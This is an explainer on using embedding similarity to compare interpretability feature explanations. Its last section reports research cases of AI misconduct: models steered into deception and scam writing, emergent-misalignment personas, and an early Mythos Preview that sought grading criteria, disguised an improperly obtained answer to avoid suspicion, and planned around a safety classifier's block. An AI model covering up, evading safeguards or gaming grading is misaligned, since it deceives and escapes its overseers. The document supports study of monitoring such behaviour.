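# Can embedding similarity judge whether two interpretability explanations agree?

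## What is a feature explanation, and why compare two of them?

A feature explanation is a short description, in ordinary language, of what kind of input makes one small part of a neural network active, or of what that part does to the network's output. "References to the Golden Gate Bridge" is an example. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, now produce millions of these descriptions, mostly written by language models. They often need to know whether two descriptions of the same part make the same claim.

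### Neurons and features

The most obvious part of a language model to describe is the neuron. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Most layers contain a feed-forward network, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate values in that calculation. A neuron fires on a token if its value for that token is positive.

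Many neurons seem to fire on unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a short sentence rarely describes one adequately.

The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a very long list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time. If $x$ is the vector of activations on some token, the SAE first computes a strength for each item $i$ on its list:

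$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The SAE then tries to rebuild $x$ from the items that remain:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and penalises large strengths, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero on any given token. Each item on the list is an SAE feature. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in English, Greek and Vietnamese text.

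Neurons have recently come back into favour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The dispute over which basis to use changes little for explanations, because both neurons and SAE features need descriptions, and the word "feature" can cover both.

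### From activating texts to a scored sentence

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described how GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. Most scored poorly, and just over 1,000 reached 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Later pipelines work in much the same way. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source version and traced one SAE feature through it.

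1. **Collect.** They ran a model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. This one was active in snippets such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".
2. **Explain.** A language model, the explainer, receives 40 activating snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens emphasised, and writes a summary. For this feature it wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that they often indicate a return or a reversal.
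3. **Score.** Another language model, or another copy of the same one, acts as the scorer. It receives the summary and a set of different snippets, and has to sort the ones that activate the feature from the ones that don't. With this summary in hand, a scorer should accept "We needed to go back" and reject "baritone Christopher Dylan".

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of explaining a million features this way at $200.

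The explanation depends heavily on which snippets are chosen in the second step. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer that sees only the strongest activations tends to write a concise, specific explanation that misses the feature's weaker activations. If the snippets come from the whole range of strengths, the explanation covers more but is sometimes too broad to mean much. Feldhus and Kopf add that explanations are sensitive to the prompt and the choice of explainer. A single feature can therefore easily get several explanations, and someone has to decide whether they differ in substance or only in wording.

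### Why there is no answer key

These features came out of training. Nobody designed them, and no document lists what they are for, so we can't simply compare each explanation with the correct one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *DECODE* that SAE features "lack ground-truth explanations".

One can still define a correct explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that refer to some concept. A causal version claims that the neuron mediates the concept inside the model. Checking "all and only" in full would require every possible text, so a scorer checks a small sample. Even a high score on the sample is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that simple rules that don't use the explanation can outscore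 language-model scorers, because the way the software builds the test items reveals the answers.

The remaining option is to compare explanations with each other. Kim and colleagues borrowed the idea from qualitative research, where several people code the same material independently and treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. For all 16,384 features of one SAE, they collected an explanation from each of three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Their working assumption was that an explanation is more likely to be reliable if several explainers agree on it.

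The other common comparison is with a stored reference label. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores explanations, and the developer of a new explainer can measure how close its output comes to them. Such a label is a fixed reference but not necessarily a correct one, and an earlier explainer may well have written it. Kim and colleagues, for example, got their GPT-4o mini and Gemini explanations from Neuronpedia. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) checks its reference explanations by showing a language model each one next to the feature's activating snippets and asking which snippets match. Its prompts include a warning to be conservative about vague labels like "things" or "important words".

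### Agreement and faithfulness

Two explanations agree if they make the same claim about a feature. An explanation is faithful if its claim is true of the feature, although *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses "faithfulness" only for a feature's causal effect on the model's output. Agreement can be assessed from the text of the two explanations alone, but assessing faithfulness requires checking an explanation against the network.

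A feature that Templeton and colleagues examined shows how the two come apart. It fires on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. Suppose two explainers see only snippets of this kind. One writes "misspelled words" and the other writes "typing errors". They agree completely. Templeton and colleagues went on to try the feature on other inputs:

| Input | Does the feature fire? | What "misspelled words" predicts |
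| --- | --- | --- |
| "rihgt" as a variable in Python, C or Scheme | Yes | Yes |
| "turn rihgt" in directions written in English | No | Yes |
| Division by zero in Python | Yes | No |

The explanation fails because the feature doesn't activate on some typos and activates in some places where there is no typo. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code. The two explainers in this story are invented, but their mistake is easy to make because both relied on the same narrow evidence.

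Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to diagnose features with the help of the explainers' consensus. For feature 582, the consensus was "careful examination of records". One researcher, who saw no pattern in the activating snippets, reread them with this phrase as a candidate explanation, found several mismatches and marked the explanation as needing revision. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that consensus among explainers may reflect shared biases. It probably sometimes does, since the explainers are all language models doing much the same task. Human checks can also be wrong. For feature 10361, the consensus was "missing", and another researcher rejected it after finding few matches, then reversed the decision after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted".

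Two explanations can also disagree when both are true, because an accurate description of what activates a neuron may have nothing in common with an accurate description of what the neuron causes. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" to the model's output in two unrelated settings: prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and prompts about the Gospel writer. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name.

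So even a perfect judge of agreement would not establish that any explanation is true. A bad judge does more damage, because if it reports agreement where there is none, it creates a false consensus that carries no information about the feature.

### Turning closeness into a number

Three explanations per feature make three pairs, so the SAE that Kim and colleagues studied has 49,152 pairs to compare. That is too many for people to read, and this SAE has far fewer features than the 34 million in Claude 3 Sonnet. Comparing embeddings takes less work. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a trained encoder assigns to a piece of text. The encoder is trained to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions.

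Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. It is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which one gets by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The vectors $a = (1, 2, 2)$ and $b = (2, 1, 2)$ have a dot product of $1 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 8$. Each has length $\sqrt{1 + 4 + 4} = 3$, so their cosine similarity is $8/9$, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. Doubling every number in $b$ would not change the result, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. If $b$ were $(2, -2, 1)$ instead, the dot product would be 0 and the vectors would be at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of components, but the arithmetic is the same.

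(Interpretability papers also use cosine similarity on the features themselves. Templeton and colleagues compared SAE features' direction vectors to find the neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. That is a comparison of directions inside the network, and it doesn't involve anybody's description of them.)

Whether a cosine of 0.89 is high depends on the cosines the encoder gives other pairs of explanations, so the useful test is whether pairs that agree get higher values than pairs that don't. The standard summary is the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case (here, a pair that agrees) above a random negative one (a pair that disagrees). Suppose three pairs that agree have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two pairs that disagree have 0.7 and 0.5. The agreeing pair has the higher cosine in five of the six possible comparisons (0.6 against 0.7 is the exception),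 so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 on average, and one that ranks every disagreeing pair above every agreeing pair gets 0.

### Two explanations with the same words

Now consider these two explanations:

- "text where the assistant deceives the user"
- "text where the user deceives the assistant"

A feature that fits the first explanation would fire when a chatbot falsely tells a customer that a refund has gone through. A feature that fits the second would fire when someone poses as a doctor to get restricted advice from a chatbot. If two explainers gave these explanations for the same feature, they would be making different claims about it, and a judge of agreement should report the difference.

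The sentences contain exactly the same words, with two nouns swapped, so counting shared words would give a score of perfect agreement. An encoder can in principle do better, because word order affects its embeddings, and the two sentences will normally get at least slightly different ones. But that difference is useful only if it is larger than the difference between sentences that mean the same thing. "Passages in which the AI lies to the person it is talking to" makes nearly the same claim as the first explanation, yet the only word they share is "the". To serve as a judge of agreement, an embedding model would have to reliably place rewordings like this one closer to the first explanation than the sentence with the roles reversed.

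## How is embedding similarity used to judge explanations?

Interpretability researchers have used the cosine between embeddings to grade a new explanation against an old one, estimate how many meanings a feature has, measure how much explainers agree, and test an explanation against texts. A misjudged pair matters more in some of these uses than in others, because each use bases a different decision on the cosine.

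### Similarity to a reference label

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen et al., 2023) studies how best to show a neuron's activating texts to an explainer. OpenAI's original prompt listed every token next to its activation value, which made it long and hard to follow. Lee and colleagues wrote four shorter prompts and recommended one called Summary, which gives the plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens.

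Comparing five prompts on thousands of neurons required a cheap measure, and they called theirs AdaCS. For each neuron $i$ it takes the new explanation $g_i$, written by GPT-3.5, and a reference explanation $r_i$, which GPT-4 had written for OpenAI's 2023 project with some extra refining steps. OpenAI's AdaV2 embedding model, $E$, turns both into vectors. A prompt's score is the average cosine over $N$ neurons:

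$$\mathrm{AdaCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(E(g_i), E(r_i)\big)$$

Lee and colleagues computed this for 3,880 neurons. They also ran the prompts on 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that OpenAI had made by hand, so that the right explanation is known. Finally, five of the authors rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the results were:

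| Prompt | AdaCS against OpenAI's explanations | AdaCS against puzzle answers | Human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.847 | 0.842 | 3.49 |
| Summary | 0.880 | 0.850 | 4.31 |
| Highlight (brackets around activating tokens) | 0.873 | 0.841 | 4.05 |
| Highlight and Summary | 0.880 | 0.851 | 4.20 |
| Highlight and Summary with activation values | 0.872 | 0.849 | 3.84 |

The original prompt ranks last in both the first column and the human ratings, which is some evidence that AdaCS works for this purpose. The results on the puzzles, the only comparison with known answers, are less encouraging. The Highlight and Original prompts tie there, although the raters scored them more than half a point apart. Lee and colleagues describe the puzzle results as borderline statistically significant.

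Cosine similarity averaged over thousands of neurons can rank prompts correctly even if it scores many individual pairs wrongly, as long as the errors affect every prompt about equally. The ranking would fail if one prompt made the explainer more likely to confuse who does what to whom, and that confusion barely changed the embeddings.

AdaCS also inherits the faults of its reference explanations. Lee and colleagues knew that OpenAI's explanations were not ground truth, so they mostly used neurons whose explanations had scored well at predicting activations. Stored labels can be much worse. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a feature in Gemma-2-9B that Neuronpedia labels "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". The paper's own explainer described the feature as references to the Dart programming language and some of its libraries.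 A text written to fit the Dart explanation activated the feature at 135.54, while a text about HTML written to fit Neuronpedia's label didn't activate it at all. If that label were the reference, an explainer that reproduced it word for word would get a perfect cosine similarity. He, Zhao and colleagues used Neuronpedia's labels to start training their explainer, but then chose between its candidate explanations by how strongly texts based on them activated the feature.

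Comparison with a roughly correct reference can also penalise a better explanation. *SAEVerbalizer* examines a feature that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The new explanation is "forever", the token on which the feature is consistently most active. Any distance between the two embeddings counts against the new explanation, even though it is more exact.

### Vision neurons and the choice of encoder

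Image-model researchers graded neuron labels by embedding similarity before AdaCS. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a model that writes a caption for the set of images that most activate a neuron. MILAN learned from human-written captions, which can also serve as references. *DeViL* (2023) trained a competing model on the same dataset of over 50,000 human descriptions and compared the outputs using BERTScore.

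BERTScore doesn't reduce a sentence to one vector. An encoder gives every token in both sentences its own vector, which depends on the words around it. BERTScore then pairs each token of the generated caption with the most similar token of the human one and averages the cosines, which gives a precision $P$. Doing the same from the human caption to the generated one gives a recall $R$, and the usual score combines them:

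$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the two captions contain the same words in a different order, every token in one also appears in the other, so the score can fall below 1 only because context changes the token vectors.

Averaged over 13 experiments, MILAN got a BERTScore of 0.362, a captioning model called ClipCap got 0.381 and DeViL got 0.382. *DeViL* concedes that these margins are small but argues that small differences in BERTScore can still indicate a reliable ranking. DeViL's lead over ClipCap was clearer on the other language metrics.

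Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, found a case with a real answer key. In the final layer of an image classifier, each neuron stands for one class, such as "sea lion", so the class name is the correct label. They measured the cosine between the class name and the label that each method gave, using two encoders. One was the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and the other was all-mpnet-base-v2, a general sentence encoder. For a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection they got:

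| Method | Cosine, CLIP encoder | Cosine, mpnet encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network Dissection (fixed list of concepts) | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect, choosing from 20,000 common words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect, choosing from the class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

CLIP-Dissect scores highest with either encoder. MILAN scores higher than Network Dissection with the CLIP encoder but lower with the mpnet encoder, so a paper that used only one encoder could have ranked either of these two older methods above the other. Absolute scores also aren't comparable across encoders, since labels that average 0.69 with one average 0.30 with the other. This is close to the easiest possible setting, because class names are mostly short noun phrases, with no negation and no one acting on anyone else.

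Both cosines are still in use. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, report them for the final layer of the same kind of network, where their method practically ties with CLIP-Dissect (0.791 against 0.794 at best with the CLIP encoder, 0.455 against 0.454 with mpnet). For the layer before, which has no class names to compare with, they generated images from each proposed label and measured how reliably those images activated the neuron. Their labels reached 86%, and CLIP-Dissect's reached 58%. The two results come from different layers, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a tie on cosine similarity is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

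### Spread among one feature's descriptions

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) compares a feature's descriptions with each other to find out whether the feature is polysemantic, so it needs no reference label.

1. Collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the feature's activations.
2. Embed the excerpts with the encoder gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct and sort them into five clusters.
3. Ask a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to describe what the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster have in common.
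4. Embed the five descriptions with the same encoder and average the cosines of all ten pairs.

If $s_1, \dots, s_5$ are the embeddings of the descriptions, the last step is

$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}\cos(s_i, s_j)$$

A low average similarity counts as evidence of several meanings, and a high one as evidence of a single meaning. This might be useful for cases like neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic (having one meaning). But PRISM's descriptions of it include numbers and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

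PRISM tested the score by replacing each feature's descriptions with five random ones. The average similarity dropped clearly for most models, so the score does respond to how related the descriptions are. In a small human comparison, one of PRISM's developers labelled the clusters of six features without seeing the model's descriptions and rated how varied each feature was. These ratings correlated highly with the automatic scores.

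The exception in the random test was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose real descriptions were often hardly more alike than random ones. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* takes this to mean that the descriptions of Llama's neurons are more diverse. Another possibility is that many of the descriptions are bad, since five wrong descriptions can easily be dissimilar even if the neuron has only one meaning. PRISM tests description quality separately by generating texts to fit a description and checking whether the feature is more active on them than on random texts. Llama's average AUROC on this test was 0.52, barely above chance.

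Conversely, descriptions may resemble each other without being true of the feature. Features from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs, had the most similar descriptions and therefore counted as the most monosemantic, but their average AUROC on the quality test was 0.43, which is below chance. These figures are rough because they come from about 60 features per model.

A neuron that fires both when an assistant deceives a user and when a user deceives an assistant might count as having two meanings. If the encoder puts those two descriptions close together, PRISM's average similarity will make the neuron look as if it has only one. Replacing the descriptions with random ones can't reveal this weakness, because random descriptions usually differ in topic too.

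### Consensus among explainers

DECODE, the system Kim and colleagues use to compare their three explainers, makes the most direct use of cosine similarity to judge agreement. An explanation often contains several claims, so DECODE first splits it into phrases at clause boundaries. It then embeds all the phrases for a feature (the main paper doesn't name the encoder) and groups them by agglomerative clustering, which starts with each phrase in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two most similar clusters until no pair is similar enough to pass a threshold. The similarity of two clusters is the average cosine similarity between the phrases in one and the phrases in the other.

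DECODE then scores the clusters. Let $N$ be the number of explainers, $p_e$ the number of phrases that explainer $e$ wrote, and $|E_k|$ the number of different explainers with a phrase in cluster $C_k$. Each phrase from explainer $e$ gets the weight $w_{e,j} = 1/p_e$, so a wordy explainer has no more influence than a terse one. The score of a cluster, and the consensus for the whole feature, are

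$$S_k = \frac{|E_k|-1}{N-1}\sum_{(e,j)\in C_k} w_{e,j}, \qquad S_{\text{consensus}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k S_k$$

With three explainers, the fraction in front of the sum is 0 if only one contributed to the cluster, 1/2 if two did and 1 if all three did.

Suppose that each explainer writes a single phrase:

- A: "the assistant deceives the user"
- B: "the AI lies to the person it is talking to"
- C: "the user deceives the assistant"

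Every phrase has weight 1. A and B make the same claim, so they should share a cluster. That cluster scores $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$, C's cluster scores 0, and the consensus is $\frac{1}{3}(1 + 0) = 1/3$. If the encoder fails to separate C from the others, there is one cluster with a score of $1 \times 3 = 3$, and the consensus is $3/3 = 1$, the highest possible value, even though one explainer contradicts the other two.

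It can go wrong in a less obvious way. Suppose the encoder is more sensitive to shared words than to roles and gives a cosine of 0.95 for A and C, 0.80 for A and B, and 0.78 for B and C. (These numbers are invented.) The clustering joins A and C first. The similarity between that pair and B is then $(0.80 + 0.78)/2 = 0.79$, and the result depends on the threshold:

| Similarity threshold | Clusters | Consensus |
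| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.95 | A / B / C | 0 |
| Between 0.79 and 0.95 | A and C / B | 1/3 |
| Below 0.79 | A, B and C | 1 |

No threshold produces the correct clusters. The middle row has the correct score only by accident, because the two contradictory phrases are grouped as the consensus and the paraphrase is left as the dissenting view. Tuning the threshold therefore can't fix an encoder that scores the contradictory pair as more similar than the paraphrase pair.

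Embedding similarity affects how DECODE's users decide whether each feature is well explained or needs a new explanation. For each cluster, they see its medoid, the phrase most similar to the others in the cluster, and a background colour that shows how strong the consensus is. With the invented cosines and a low threshold, they would see "the assistant deceives the user" with full consensus. They can still catch the mistake by moving the cursor over the cluster, which highlights the original phrases. But the three researchers who tested DECODE gave final labels by hand to only 88, 85 and 106 of the 16,384 features. Classifiers labelled the rest, and the inputs they used to judge explanations included measures of consensus. Kim and colleagues also report that, for clear features, the researchers could judge confidently from consensus alone.

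### An explanation against texts

Embedding scoring, one of the methods that Paulo and colleagues introduced, takes one explanation and a set of texts, some of which activate the feature. Because there is no second explanation, the result is evidence about faithfulness, whereas AdaCS and DECODE's consensus score measure agreement.

The method treats the explanation as a search query. Paulo and colleagues put it after an instruction to retrieve sentences that could be related to it, and embedded the whole query with Stella-400M, an encoder with 400 million parameters. They embedded the texts with the same model, typically 100 that activate the feature and 100 random ones that don't. The score is the AUROC of the cosines:

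$$\text{score} = \Pr\big[\cos(q, t^{+}) > \cos(q, t^{-})\big]$$

where $q$ is the embedded query, $t^{+}$ a random activating text and $t^{-}$ a random non-activating one. A good explanation should be closer to the activating texts. In one set of tests, the median was 0.67 to 0.69 for real explanations, depending on the source of the texts, and 0.51 for random explanations.

Embedding scoring is attractive because it is cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring explanations for 100,000 features costs $50, compared with $588 when a large language model classifies the texts. They recommend embedding scoring for testing explanations quickly and finding bad ones that need more work, but not for final judgments, because it correlates only weakly with human ratings. DECODE includes it as one of three measures of faithfulness.

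An explanation may not resemble a text that fits it. Paulo and colleagues discuss a feature whose explanation is about logical operators and conjunctions, and which fires on "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. A language model given the explanation could predict the feature's activations well (a correlation of 0.73), but the embedding score was 0.43 because a sentence about costs does not resemble a remark about grammar. Another feature, explained as words that connect clauses or indicate movement or progression, got an embedding score of 0.74 although the same kind of prediction almost completely failed (a correlation of 0.04). The encoder detected that most of the activating sentences mention motion, but that was not enough to locate the tokens on which the feature fires.

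The random texts are the main difficulty with reversed explanations. If a feature fires when a chatbot deceives a customer, for example, the explanation "the user deceives the assistant" is wrong. But it is probably closer to dialogues about deception than to random web pages about frozen pizza or football, so it could score nearly as well as the correct one. Paulo and colleagues recognise the general problem that random non-activating texts are too varied to show whether a feature fires on a token everywhere or only in a certain context. They suggest taking non-activating texts from features with similar directions inside the network, which would help here if one of those features fired on the reversed case.

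### Searching for features and merging duplicates

People who search for features by topic also often use embeddings. In *ConceptViz* (2025), a visual tool for exploring SAEs, a user types a query such as "plant", and the system calculates its semantic similarity to the stored explanations. The user then chooses an SAE based on a heat map that shows which layers have the closest matches. The tool also plots this similarity against the features' actual activations, which can reveal an explanation that doesn't fit its feature.

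False matches do little harm in a search, because the user then inspects the feature. Missed matches are harder to notice, and they matter when someone concludes that a model lacks a feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) used semantic search over embedded explanations to look for depth and perspective features, which earlier work had described as unique to the vision model DinoV2. The search found apparent examples in a different model, SigLIP. The paper calls these findings anecdotal, but a positive result is fairly safe because the features can be inspected. Finding nothing would have been much weaker evidence that SigLIP lacks these features, since they might exist under labels whose embeddings are far from the query.

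An SAE may divide one concept among several features. To find such duplicates and merge them, researchers mostly compare the features' directions or activations in the network rather than their explanations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call features redundant if their decoder directions, the vectors they write back into the model, are nearly identical. DECODE also uses the cosine between decoder directions to find candidates, and then a person compares the activating texts. One researcher found a feature for "state" and another for words beginning with "sta" other than "state". Reading the texts side by side revealed this arbitrary division, which wasn't apparent from the separate explanations even though each was accurate enough.

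Even inside the network, two features can be similar in one way but not another. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) distinguishes similarity of decoder directions, of activation patterns across inputs, and of effects on the model's output. It proves that two features can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation correlation of 0, or the reverse, even when the SAE reconstructs the model's activations perfectly.

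Researchers also merge features in attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the output on a particular prompt. These graphs are hard to read until similar features are grouped into supernodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) merges features that have the same role and exactly the same name, which comes from a token such as "Texas". *ADAG* (2026) ignores names and clusters features by what influences them and what they influence. Its similarity measure penalises features whose profiles are anticorrelated, so that a supernode doesn't mix features with opposing effects on the output.

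When a match depends on the descriptions themselves, a language model usually compares them. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) gives a language model a catalogue of one-sentence descriptions and asks for the most closely related features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses stricter prompts, which separate features that promote a word, features that represent the concept, and features that suppress the word. The prompts also say that "surface overlap is never enough reason to merge groups" with different meanings. "Say Texas" and "suppress Texas" share their most distinctive word but have opposite effects on the output, so a judge that compared only topics would be likely to merge them.

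## Which differences between explanations matter for safety?

Safety researchers use feature explanations as evidence about what a model is doing, for example whether it is lying or only reading about a lie. Six kinds of difference can change the conclusion even if two explanations share most of their words:

| Difference | Explanation | Minimal change | What depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
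| Polarity | "the assistant refuses a dangerous request" | "the assistant grants a dangerous request" | Whether the safeguard worked |
| Agency | "the assistant deceives the user" | "the user deceives the assistant" | Whose behaviour is the problem |
| Intent | "the assistant misstates a fact by mistake" | "the assistant misstates a fact on purpose" | Whether the model is wrong or dishonest |
| Stance | "advice encouraging reckless schemes" | "advice discouraging reckless schemes" | Whether the text is harmful or protective |
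| Strength | "rules the assistant must follow" | "rules the assistant may follow" | Whether ignoring them is a violation |
| Role in the model | "detects unsafe code" | "makes the model write unsafe code" | Whether changing the feature would change behaviour |

Real labels are often too short to settle these points. Researchers who used them usually had to read the text around an activation or steer the model, meaning they raised or lowered a feature's strength and watched how the output changed.

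### Polarity and stance

Claude 3 Sonnet normally refuses to explain how to make methamphetamine. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers looked for the cause of this refusal and estimated that the largest contribution to the word "cannot" came from a feature that fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. Fixing the strength of another feature, which fires on scam emails, at ten times its usual maximum made the model write a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write. Both features respond to harmful topics, but the first supports refusal and the second can override it. Suppressing both to make the model safer might make it more willing to give drug recipes.

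The same researchers asked the model questions about itself and listed the features that became active. One fires on statements that machines "lack human qualities like consciousness, emotions, or moral agency". Replace "lack" with "have", and the same activation would look like a hint that the model represents itself as conscious. (They cautioned against drawing conclusions of this kind from any of these features.)

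Stance matters in OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, becomes malicious on unrelated topics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the activity of 2.1 million SAE features in GPT-4o before and after such training. They steered with the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misbehaviour. Steering towards the top feature, "toxic persona", raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 57%. Several of the others involve sarcasm, including one labelled "bad-advice satire encouraging unethical or reckless schemes".

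Wang and colleagues used these labels to propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters that would give it, along with the rest of their behaviour. If the satire label had read "discouraging" instead of "encouraging", it would have suggested that the model had learned to warn people, which would not explain the misbehaviour.

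An explainer could also make that mistake with another of the ten features, which has the short label "what not to do". That label sounds like safety advice, but the longer one is "sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense", and steering towards the feature made 15% of answers misaligned. An explainer that took the sarcasm literally could have labelled the feature as warnings. The basic finding doesn't depend on one model's labels, though. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a persona direction with a causal role in Qwen2.5, a family of models with downloadable weights.

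### Agency, intent and strength

Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature labelled "secrecy or discreetness", which doesn't specify who is keeping the secret. Clamping the feature at five times its maximum activation made the model plan, in a scratchpad, to lie to the user, so in this experiment the model was the one keeping the secret. If the model had instead begun to suspect the user of hiding something, the feature might have been useful for spotting manipulative users, but it wouldn't have been evidence about the model's own honesty.

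Developers now use such labels in system cards, which report their tests of new models. Anthropic used SAE features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April, it monitored training transcripts for features related to deception, cheating and other concerns. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. An automated pipeline then discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. In one flagged transcript, the model searched a filesystem for the criteria for grading its work while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. The label would fit equally well if someone were manipulating the model, so a reader needs the transcript to tell the two cases apart.

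Intent can be hard to read from a transcript. Claude 3 Sonnet has one feature for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise, though the words can be almost identical. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the model normally pointed out that it is old, but clamping the sycophantic praise feature made the model call it brilliant. That feature's label supports the conclusion that the model was flattering the user, whereas a "sarcastic praise" label would make the same answer look like mockery.

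A more serious case comes from an early version of Mythos Preview. Its instructions forbade it to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No concerning features were active as it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the search was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became active. The model then submitted the answer, deliberately widening the confidence interval so that it wouldn't look suspiciously precise. As it did this, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active.

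Anthropic concluded that an accident had turned into a cover-up. If the feature had been labeled "reporting suspicions" instead of "avoiding suspicion", it would have suggested that the model was about to confess. Anthropic's conclusion rests on the model's open reasoning about how to look plausible as well as on the labels.

The strength of a directive, such as "must" versus "may", rarely affects the conclusions in the published examples. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), a follow-up to the persona work, labels one feature "directive advice" and describes it as covering both imperatives and recommendations. The paper's conclusion doesn't require separating them. The difference matters more when a label is evidence of rule-breaking. In another Mythos Preview transcript, a "policy violation" feature fired when the model tried to write a dangerous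 permissions flag into a script, and again when it acknowledged that a safety classifier had been right to block it. Anthropic read this as recognition that the action was disallowed. That evidence would be weaker if the feature also responded to actions that a policy only advises against.

The model then planned a way around the block. Features for evasion and secrecy fired, but a separate tool that turns activations into sentences described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around the block and didn't show that the model thought the workaround was wrong.

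### Detecting a concept or producing it

A label like "unsafe code" could mean that a feature fires when the model reads unsafe code, that it makes the model write unsafe code, or both. In Claude 3 Sonnet, clamping an unsafe-code feature at five times its maximum made the model write a buffer overflow, a common security bug. Mythos Preview has a feature with nearly the same label, "unsafe and risky code", which was active while the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials. Strongly amplifying this feature made the model stop, flag the task as unsafe and refuse to continue. Steering against it also reduced this searching, but the model continued the task by ordinary means.

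Anthropic suggests that such features represent both a forbidden action and its bad reputation. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common, but at higher strengths the model mostly refused. The two models had different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but a reader could not have predicted opposite effects from the labels alone.

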